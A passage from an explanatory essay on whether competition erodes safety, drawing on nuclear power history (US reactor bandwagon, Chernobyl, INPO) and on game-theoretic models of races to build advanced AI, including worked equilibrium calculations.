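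Westinghouse responded with turnkey offers too. Energetics' *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) counts 14 turnkey plants, and Walker and Wellock put the manufacturers' losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Jack Devanney, who campaigns for nuclear power, suggests in *Where did the turnkey contracts go* that the manufacturers accepted losses on construction to win profitable fuel contracts. He also notes that people disagree about how much GE lost at Oyster Creek. One critic of the industry claimed that the plant cost as much as $90 million.

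The offers worked. A former utility president called what followed the "great bandwagon market".

| Year | Reactors ordered in the US | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Price was only one reason for the rush. Utilities had begun to share power with their neighbours, which made large plants less risky, and coal was being criticised for polluting the air. Utilities also ran less risk than the manufacturers. Most were regional monopolies, and state regulators let them earn a return on whatever they invested. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, calls this a de facto insurance policy for utilities that committed themselves to an experimental technology. When the manufacturers stopped offering fixed prices, the risk of cost overruns passed to the utilities and their customers.

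The plants also grew quickly in size. Manufacturers had told utilities that bigger reactors would produce cheaper power, and designs went from 500 to 800 and then 1,000 megawatts within a few years. Engineers had operating experience only with reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. By the time Oyster Creek began running in 1969, the AEC had issued permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". The same approach was already causing problems in coal plants, where one utility executive said he had hoped the huge new machines would run just like the old ones, but they did not.

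### What the larger reactors did to the safety case

A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are still decaying. A larger core produces more of this heat. Experts trusted the containment buildings of earlier reactors to hold even if the core melted, but when manufacturers made cores larger, they did not enlarge the buildings in proportion. The advisory committee warned that molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor. In October 1967 an AEC task force agreed that containment could fail if the emergency cooling system did. Utilities ordered 55 reactors from 1965 through 1967.

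Public safety now depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at close to full size. The AEC had been planning a test reactor since the early 1960s, but it kept moving money from safety research to the fast breeder reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. They heated a model core nine inches long, let its water escape through a break, and pumped in emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the coolant ran out through the break without reaching the core.

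The tests showed that the engineers' calculation methods could not be trusted yet. They did not show that the real systems would fail, because a real core is sixteen times as long as the model and differs from it in other ways too. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from its oversight committee in Congress, and hurried out interim rules that forced some plants to run at lower power. Public hearings then took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The larger test reactor did not run with a nuclear core until the end of 1978. Emergency water did reach that core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted.

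The AEC's reviewers were also overwhelmed. Between 1965 and 1970, their workload rose by about 600% but their number by only about 50%, so each reviewer had nearly five times as much work. Some evidence suggests that longer reviews made reactors safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American reactors, finds that a 10% longer review for an operating licence was associated with about 4% fewer reportable safety events a month. The association holds after controlling for many other factors, but reactors with longer reviews may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

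Costs rose sharply after the rush. Devanney estimates that almost all the plants begun between 1964 and 1968 cost less than $2,000 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars, while plants of the same size could cost $10,000 or more by the mid-1970s. Supporters of nuclear power disagree about the cause. Some blame manufacturers for repeatedly changing their designs, but the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames regulation. The explanations overlap because some new rules dealt with problems the larger designs had created, and builders had to apply those rules to half-finished plants.

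The American market therefore supports part of the claim about competition. Two rivals sold dozens of reactors before they knew what the plants would cost or whether the emergency cooling would work. The losses, however, were mostly financial. Devanney points out that the early plants harmed no member of the public and produced very cheap electricity for decades. The AEC had required backup equipment and pessimistic assumptions, which provided a safety margin despite how much was still unknown.

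### Chernobyl, where there was no competitor

The reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were RBMKs, a type in which graphite slows the neutrons and water carries away the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam bubbles, or voids, absorb fewer, so more neutrons are left to split uranium. The extra power boils more water, which raises the power again. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient.

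The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* explains that a fresh RBMK core had a negative void coefficient, which became positive as the fuel aged. The designers made this worse by letting operators remove fixed absorbers and keep the fuel in longer. In an aged core, losing all the water would have raised the multiplication factor by four to five times the increase needed for prompt criticality, the point at which delayed neutrons no longer slow the reaction.

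The control rods also had a flaw. A 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below each absorbing rod to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre-high core, with about 1.25 metres of water above and below. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could at first raise the power in the lower part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

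Soviet engineers measured this effect in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl. In February 1984 the RBMK's designers sent out a letter, with the director of Chernobyl on the mailing list, that the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in an unofficial translation. The designers called the effect "a known phenomenon" and reported that it was small. It had never appeared when all the rods dropped together, because some rods were always partway in already and outweighed it. The designers suggested several remedies, including a limit on how many rods operators could raise completely.

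On the night of 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. They had raised almost all the control rods, so the condition that had reassured the designers no longer held. When they triggered the shutdown, the descending rods probably added the final increase in power that destroyed the reactor. At first Soviet officials blamed the operators almost entirely, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers largely accepted this. In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the advisers moved much of the blame to the design, although they still thought the operators had acted very unwisely.

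A Soviet commission's report, which the advisers printed with their own, shows how the warning went unheeded. The chief designer announced changes to the rods but never made them, and nobody imposed the limit on raising the rods. Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test and later went to prison for the accident, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the operators' documents never mentioned that the shutdown system could increase the power. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the advisers also found that, although the chief designer had told the plants about the effect, nobody had added his recommended precautions to their operating instructions. After a partly similar accident near Leningrad in 1975, officials blamed a manufacturing defect, and the operators at Chernobyl never learned the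 real causes.

The pressure came from production targets. In 1966 the Soviet government approved 8 gigawatts of RBMK reactors. Planners at Chernobyl compared three designs and found the RBMK the worst on engineering and economic grounds, but its equipment was easier to get. The designers also avoided sudden shutdowns where they could, because the reactors supplied a large share of the power on their grids. The regulator was too weak to resist, and the design broke several Soviet safety rules. Less than seven weeks after the accident, officials announced the main technical fixes, many of which engineers had proposed years earlier.

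People can therefore deploy a dangerous technology too soon even without market competition. A production target can discourage a planner from waiting, much as a rival can discourage a firm. The AEC and the Soviet ministries were also alike in a way unrelated to markets, because in both countries the people responsible for building reactors had power over the people checking them. Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, when it replaced the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

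The lack of competitors may even have made the Soviet warning easier to ignore. American critics could take the AEC to court and demand public hearings, but in the Soviet Union nobody outside the system could do either. Private companies mishandle warnings too, however. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, warned in writing that this could uncover a reactor's core. His company did not pass the warning on to its other customers, one of which ran the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 operators there made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and little radiation escaped.

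### Utilities that inspected each other

Nine months later, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect their own plants. According to the National Academies, the NRC was considering stricter rules in the same period, so the utilities had a reason to show that they could police themselves. A deeper reason was that a bad accident at one company might turn the public against all of them. Walter McCarthy, the chief executive of Detroit Edison, told his colleagues that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

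Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, takes its title from this idea. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of about twenty people, including experienced staff from other utilities. The team spends a couple of weeks watching how people work and examining the equipment, then grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives hear them at a closed annual meeting, where running one of the worst plants in the country is embarrassing.

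Financial pressure adds to the embarrassment. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting their premiums. According to Regulation, by 2002 each operator had to carry $200 million of its own accident liability insurance under Price-Anderson. Above that amount, all the reactor owners share the cost of an accident at any one plant, so a careless operator is a financial risk to the others.

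INPO's influence was clearest at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where it had much more influence after the government closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January, INPO's president told the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its management had failed, and the company's top executives soon left.

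American reactors produced less than half of their possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, according to *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services and Nuclear Power Industries* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012). The paper gives INPO much of the credit for the gains in safety and reliability. But the NRC became stricter and operators gained experience over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO also missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, as did the NRC. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

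Some people saw INPO's success as a sign that the government had given up. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

Self-policing worked as well as it did because of some unusual conditions. Coal and gas plants could replace reactors, so voters could give up nuclear power after another accident, and every owner knew it. Most utilities did not compete for customers, so they could easily share what they learned. Taylor and Wolak add that regulators limited the companies' revenues, so a utility gained little by taking risks. They warn that this protection has weakened as more plants sell power in competitive markets. The companies also ran similar reactors, so staff from one plant could judge another. Finally, the NRC could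 close a plant that ignored its peers.

Offshore oil shows what can happen without these conditions. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the American oil industry's main lobby group also wrote the industry's safety standards. One industry representative said the standards expressed the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules that almost every operator could already meet. From 2004 to 2009, the offshore death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. According to Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, the commission advised the oil industry to create a body like INPO to supplement government regulation.

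AI companies share some of the nuclear utilities' fear that one company's disaster would hurt them all. But they compete hard for customers, and no regulator like the NRC backs their pledges.

### Whether caution cost more lives than it saved

Many supporters of nuclear power think the caution that followed did more harm. When a utility doesn't build a reactor, it usually burns coal or gas instead, and the pollution kills people every year even without an accident.

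The best-known estimate comes from the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, who calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. In 2017 Peter Lang, an Australian engineer, concluded that up to 9.5 million more people might have been saved if the early growth of nuclear power and the early fall in its costs had continued until 2015.

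Benjamin Sovacool and several other energy researchers objected that Kharecha and Hansen's 2013 estimate compared nuclear power only with fossil fuels, and not also with energy efficiency and renewable sources. The death rate from coal is also uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. Lang's figure is much less certain, because it assumes that trends from an industry's first few years would have continued for nearly half a century.

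Caution only partly explains why construction stopped. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and borrowing became expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every American reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, so the industry was in trouble before Three Mile Island.

Extra safety measures don't always make a plant safer. Nichols and Wildavsky point out in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that each new device interacts with the rest of the plant and can create new ways for it to fail. The federal government now seems to think the rules went too far. It is pressing the NRC to reform so that the country can build more reactors (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026).

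A rough calculation suggests that testing first might have led to many more deaths from coal power. Kharecha and Hansen assumed about 29 deaths for each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal. At that rate, a coal plant replacing one 1,000-megawatt reactor kills about 200 people a year. If the AEC had delayed the 55 reactors ordered between 1965 and 1967 for three years to test emergency cooling properly, and coal had replaced them all, the delay would have killed around 33,000 people, far more than any American reactor accident has killed.

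But one reactor running for forty years saves about 8,000 lives on the same assumptions. If the delay had led utilities to finish four or five of the more than one hundred reactors they cancelled, it would have saved as many lives as it lost. Nobody knows whether earlier tests would have prevented any of those cancellations. However, Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC damaged its credibility by rushing to settle the cooling question before it had fully evaluated the evidence, and public trust was one thing the industry later lacked.

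## How a race lowers safety: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Reactor builders had production targets, subsidies and weak regulators as well as rivals, so we can't tell from their history how much effect rivalry has by itself. A mathematical model can isolate rivalry, but only by leaving out nearly everything else. The best-known such model for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

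Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine n teams racing to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winning team's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never switch on an AI.

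A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

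The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest possible one by doing this, provided the stronger team takes every precaution. If μ is 10, dropping precautions seldom changes who wins. Nothing in the model is specific to AI, and Armstrong and colleagues say it also applies to other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

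### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard advanced AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since the teams are all in the same position, there is an equilibrium in which they choose the same safety level s and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

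To find s, suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its score rises by ε. This turns a narrow defeat into a win with probability ε/μ, however many rivals there are.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut therefore gains the team ε · se/μ on average.
3. The team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail. The cut therefore costs it ε/n on average.
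4. In equilibrium the team can't gain by changing s, so the gain equals the cost: se/μ = 1/n.

Rearranging gives

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams take full precautions and s is 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. The results for μ = 1 are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | Safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

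Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely, because neither team then minds losing enough to cut corners on safety. Adding teams raises the risk. A team gains as much from cutting corners against four rivals as against one, but it risks less by doing so, because only the winner's carelessness matters and each team is less likely to win a crowded race.

Every team would be better off if all of them took full precautions. With two teams and e = 1, each would win half the time and its AI would always work, so its expected payoff would be 0.5. In the race, each still wins half the time, but its AI works only half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25.

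However, full precautions are not an equilibrium. If one team takes them, the other does best by cutting its own safety to about 0.82, which lets it win two races out of three and raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. The first team then has a reason to cut its safety too, and the two keep responding to each other until both reach 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet, and suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through similar small reductions.

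### When teams know their own strength, or everyone's

In what Armstrong and colleagues call the private information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Able teams can take more precautions and still expect to win, while weak teams have little chance of winning unless they take more risks with safety.

The two-team case with e = 1 shows how the calculation works. Suppose each team chooses safety in proportion to its capability x, so that s = kx and its score is (1 − k)x. A cut of ε now lets it overtake a rival whose capability is higher by up to ε/(1 − k), which happens with probability ε/((1 − k)μ). Winning is worth kx. The team would have won with probability x/μ anyway, so the cut costs it ε · x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives k = 1 − k, so k is a half. The general result is

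s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, but it may not be very capable, and then its AI is dangerous.

In the third case, public information, every team knows every capability. Only the gap Δ between the best two teams now matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it receives s(1 − e). The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team doesn't bother to compete:

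s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e,

again up to a maximum of 1. The leader always wins, but it takes fewer precautions the closer its rival is. With e = 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 causes a disaster nine times out of ten.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, with e = 1, gives these risks of disaster.

| μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
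| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. If a team can't tell whether the race is close, a small cut in safety only slightly raises its chance of winning. But a team that knows it is just behind can work out exactly how large a cut would win the race, so the leader has to cut its own safety to deter that team from trying.

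At μ = 1.5, almost all the added risk comes from teams learning their own capability, and learning their rivals' adds only two percentage points. Learning rivals' capability adds much more risk when capability matters more. With private information, the winner takes less than full precautions only if every team is weak, while with public information it does so whenever a rival is close behind. When μ is 10, two teams both fall below 2, the capability at which they would take full precautions, only 4% of the time, but they are within 1 of each other 19% of the time.

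Armstrong and colleagues report two exceptions. First, public information can be safer than private information if both enmity and μ are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, their formulas give a risk of 67% with public information and 78% with private. Second, lowering enmity helps more when information is public. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety in a close public race, but raises a team's safety by only a third when its information is private.

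The other exception is that extra teams can reduce the risk when information is private and ability matters a lot. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With public information, the same change raises the risk from 12% to 27%.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them and directing research towards approaches in which teams gain little by being careless. They are more cautious about secrecy because, although it can lower the risk in their model, it also makes trust harder to build. Teams that don't trust each other will find it hard to agree on anything safer than the equilibrium. Companies today can also test the models their rivals release, so their situation is probably closer to the public-information case than that of researchers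 in 2013.

### Luck, and races between states

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Real research depends partly on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If a state's score is k₁ and its rival's is k₂, it wins with probability

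exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

They call m decisiveness. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and when m is extremely large, the higher score nearly always wins, as in the original model. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 65% of the time if m is 6 and 99% of the time if m is 50.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because in a less decisive race a state hardly improves its chances by giving up safety. Luck also changes the result about information. States that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the relaxing effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their simulations, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. Ignorance of one's own capability is still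 at least as safe as private information.

Even in a decisive race, public and private information can lead to similar levels of risk. With no luck involved, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% for both at these settings. The finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous is therefore much less robust than the findings about enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States believed it was behind and quickly built long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had revealed its true strength. By contrast, the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed that the race was close,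 and the United States sped up its own satellite programme, putting a satellite in orbit four months later.

These cases are weak evidence for the model. After the United States knew it was far ahead, it went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which isn't how a leader behaves in the model. The model also assumes that a failure endangers the whole world, which a failed satellite launch does not.

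The history of the atomic bomb fits their account of decisiveness a little better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer, and secrecy and spending had grown. But the growth in secrecy doesn't necessarily mean that physicists were taking fewer precautions.

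Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine what happens when the loser's carelessness affects the risk of disaster, for instance because both teams run dangerous tests before either wins. Suppose two teams know nothing about their capabilities, μ and e are both 1, and both teams' precautions count equally towards safety. The equilibrium level of safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Precautions are worth less to each team because it now controls only half of its own safety. The original model may therefore understate the danger when several developers use risky systems at the same time.

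Enmity in their model depends on the technology as well as on how the states feel about each other. Even bitter rivals would sacrifice little safety for a slightly better fighter jet, because losing that race would do them little harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state that cares strongly about avoiding disaster will take fewer precautions when racing a careless rival than when racing a careful one. They expect democracies to be more careful than autocracies, so a democracy would take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

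### More firms, and what governments could change

Besides choosing how careful to be, companies have to divide money, staff and computing power between moving fast and making their systems safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this division. Firms in the model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the chance of "doom", the paper's word for a global catastrophe.

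The three economists find that if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, the companies keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

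An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Five identical firms are racing. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −3 to every firm, and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. Even the winner's expected payoff from reaching AGI is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff from racing is 0.2 × 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.76. If it leaves and the others carry on as before, its expected payoff is −0.90. Leaving would be better only if the firm's departure alone cut the risk to about 25% or less.

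This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to develop it. Bueno de Mesquita also says firms may support regulation partly because common rules would reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. The model doesn't show that any particular company thinks this way, since a company could issue the same warnings for publicity or to burden smaller competitors.

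Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider several government policies. Merging firms can help, for the reason already given. Limiting each firm's resources always delays AGI, but it raises the risk when there are few firms and lowers it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between a few firms more dangerous by leaving them less to spend on safety. A cautious public project could also help, because it might reach AGI first and might make private firms more careful.

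One firm could also make a binding promise to slow down. UChicago Harris reports a model in which rivals should respond to a credible promise by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. The 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model gives a similar result for two teams when neither knows who is ahead. If one team binds itself to full precautions, its rival's best level of safety rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The careful team wins only a third of the time, but its payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Its rival's payoff rises further, to 0.54, so each team would rather the other made the promise.

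The promise backfires if the teams know each other's capabilities. A leader committed to full precautions then loses for certain to a close rival, which can win by cutting its safety by slightly more than their capability gap. In these models, unilateral promises work best when nobody can tell exactly what it would take to win.

Models give different results for how the number of competitors affects risk. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which covers both the atomic bomb and AI, the risk is highest with two competitors, because a small advantage helps less against a large field. In the no-information version of the 2013 model, a small advantage helps just as much however many rivals there are, so extra teams add to the risk. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also finds that more companies usually mean more risk. If each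 company adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, it may respond to new rivals by putting less of its computing power into research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Gan also estimates how much of the danger comes from the prize. In one scenario, three racing companies go from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interests, they take 69 months and the risk is 4%. The difference has two causes: the companies compete for the prize, and each counts only its own share of the harm. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference, averaged over the order in which the two causes are removed. If the risk at full speed is 25%, that share falls to 44%. These figures aren't a forecast, because Gan takes the speed and the 75% from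 another group's scenario and sets the strength of competition so that racing companies choose that speed.

### Dropping the assumptions

In the original model, one winner takes the whole prize, though the other teams may place some value on a rival's success. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists reasons to doubt that one developer would take the whole prize in AI. Several developers might succeed at nearly the same time, or spying, independent discovery or the spread of knowledge might prevent anyone from keeping the technology to themselves. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft by Leonard Dung and a co-author, makes the related argument that people who favour racing overestimate what the winner would gain.

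If coming second is less bad than developers think, enmity is effectively lower and the race is safer. An agreement to share the winner's gains would have the same effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the 2013 model to such agreements. In the two-team race with μ and e at 1, suppose the winner must give its rival a quarter of the prize. A rival's success is then worth a third as much as one's own, so e falls to two thirds and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. Giving away a third of the prize removes the risk. The agreement works only if both teams believe the winner will pay, and payment may be hard to guarantee once the winner has an extremely powerful AI.

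Several winners could also mean several dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the risk rises when more than one developer's carelessness can cause harm. Dropping the assumption of a single winner therefore makes the race safer if it mainly divides the prize more equally, but more dangerous if it mainly leads more developers to deploy the technology.

Gan considers an extreme case in which every company publishes its research findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would have agreed on. In the 2013 model, by contrast, evenly matched teams who know each other's capabilities take no precautions, because they can still pull ahead by cutting corners. Publishing how capable a system is can therefore make a race more dangerous, even if publishing how to build it would end the race. Real companies publish late and keep some findings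 private, and Gan notes that openness also helps foreign rivals.

The 2013 model also assumes that making AI safer always slows its development. More recent models often do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between countries, treats safety as "a tax on capability". Its countries either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A common reply is that customers prefer safe products, so precautions can help a company compete. The 2013 model can include this. Suppose that customers' preferences give a team back a fraction b of the ground it loses through precautions. Its score is then c − (1 − b)s, and with no information the equilibrium becomes

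s = μ/((1 − b)en).

When μ and e are 1 and b is 0.5, the risk falls from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. If b is 1 or more, precautions don't set a team back in the race, and every team takes full precautions. Some AI companies hope to start a "race to the top" of this kind, in which rivals copy a careful company because being careful is good for business.

The size of b depends on what customers can see. A business will notice if an AI system keeps making mistakes, and may pay more for a reliable one. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance of a disaster that mostly harms other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are spread widely, come late or are hard to trace to their source.

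Competition can also leave companies with less money to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on an AI system from a shared provider. Firms that compete on safety invest more in it, but stronger competition also cuts the profits that fund this investment, so total investment may fall. The reply about customers is therefore strongest for visible faults in a profitable market, and weak for the kind of disaster in the 2013 model.

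Making safety easier to achieve may not help as reliably as the formula implies. Stafford and colleagues find that what they call risk compensation can partly or wholly cancel out the benefit of safety research. If researchers make a powerful but dangerous version of a technology somewhat safer, a state that would have used a weaker version may use the dangerous one instead. This can't happen in the 2013 model because there is only one version to build.

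Finally, each team in the 2013 model chooses its level of safety only once. A real developer can change its mind, and may become much more careful if it discovers that its next system could be catastrophic. This weakens the result that teams are safer when they don't know their own capability, because those teams may not realise they need to be careful.

Time also changes which races are most dangerous. In the 2013 model with public information, the danger is greatest when teams are evenly matched. Stafford and colleagues let states wait and learn from one period to the next, and find that a state that is somewhat behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. The trailing state cuts corners on safety if enmity is high and it still has a chance, because it can't expect to win otherwise, but it holds back if enmity is moderate or it is hopelessly behind.

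In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh point out that a model in which rivals choose only once leaves out whether they can see and respond to each other. When they can, a company that stops may lead its rival to stop too, so knowing what a rival is doing can make both safer.

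## Whether a danger shared by all makes rivals stop

Economists disagree about whether rivals who can see and respond to each other will stop out of fear of a disaster that would ruin them all. Some argue that this fear isn't enough, because a developer that holds back still suffers the disaster if its rival goes ahead. Others find that a large enough danger can stop both. The two groups differ mainly over what each developer expects the other to do.

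### The value of waiting

An investment is irreversible if the investor can't get the money back. If its value is also uncertain, the investor can gain by waiting to learn more. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build, and next year the investor will find out whether it is worth 170 or 50, which are equally likely. Building today brings an expected profit of 10. Waiting brings an expected profit of 35 (ignoring interest), because the investor builds only if the factory will be worth 170, which gives an even chance of making 70.

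*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) reports that, for reasonable assumptions, it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, gives a formula for a firm with no rivals. If the value of its project fluctuates but doesn't grow on average, the firm should invest once the project is worth β/(β − 1) times its cost, where

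β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the interest rate and σ measures how much the value fluctuates in a year. If r is 4%, the firm waits until the project is worth twice its cost when σ is 20%, and 3.7 times its cost when σ is 40%.

Preemption can destroy the value of delay, as in the earlier example of a developer with a rival. Weeds notes that if the first of two equal firms to act takes everything, delay has no value, and a firm invests as soon as it expects any profit.

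Firms have less incentive to preempt a rival when moving first doesn't guarantee winning. In Weeds's model, a firm that starts research may take years to win the patent, and its rival can still overtake it. Each firm also knows that starting will prompt the other to start, so in some cases both wait longer than a firm without a rival would.

### The suicide region

Building a technology that might destroy everyone should be an extreme case of an irreversible and uncertain investment, so waiting should be very valuable. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan argues that competition removes almost all the value of waiting in a race to build AGI.

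His model has two players, such as the United States and China. The first to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. AGI is worth V if it works, and the leader pays a cost I to deploy it. The follower gets a share S of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The probability that AGI works safely is

π = 1 − exp(−λτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning. If AGI fails, each player loses D, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are

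leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. When a player compares leading with following, it subtracts one payoff from the other and the disaster drops out. The player prefers to lead if

(1 − 2S)πV > I.

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. If the follower gets nothing, a player deploys as soon as the expected prize πV exceeds the cost I, however large D is.

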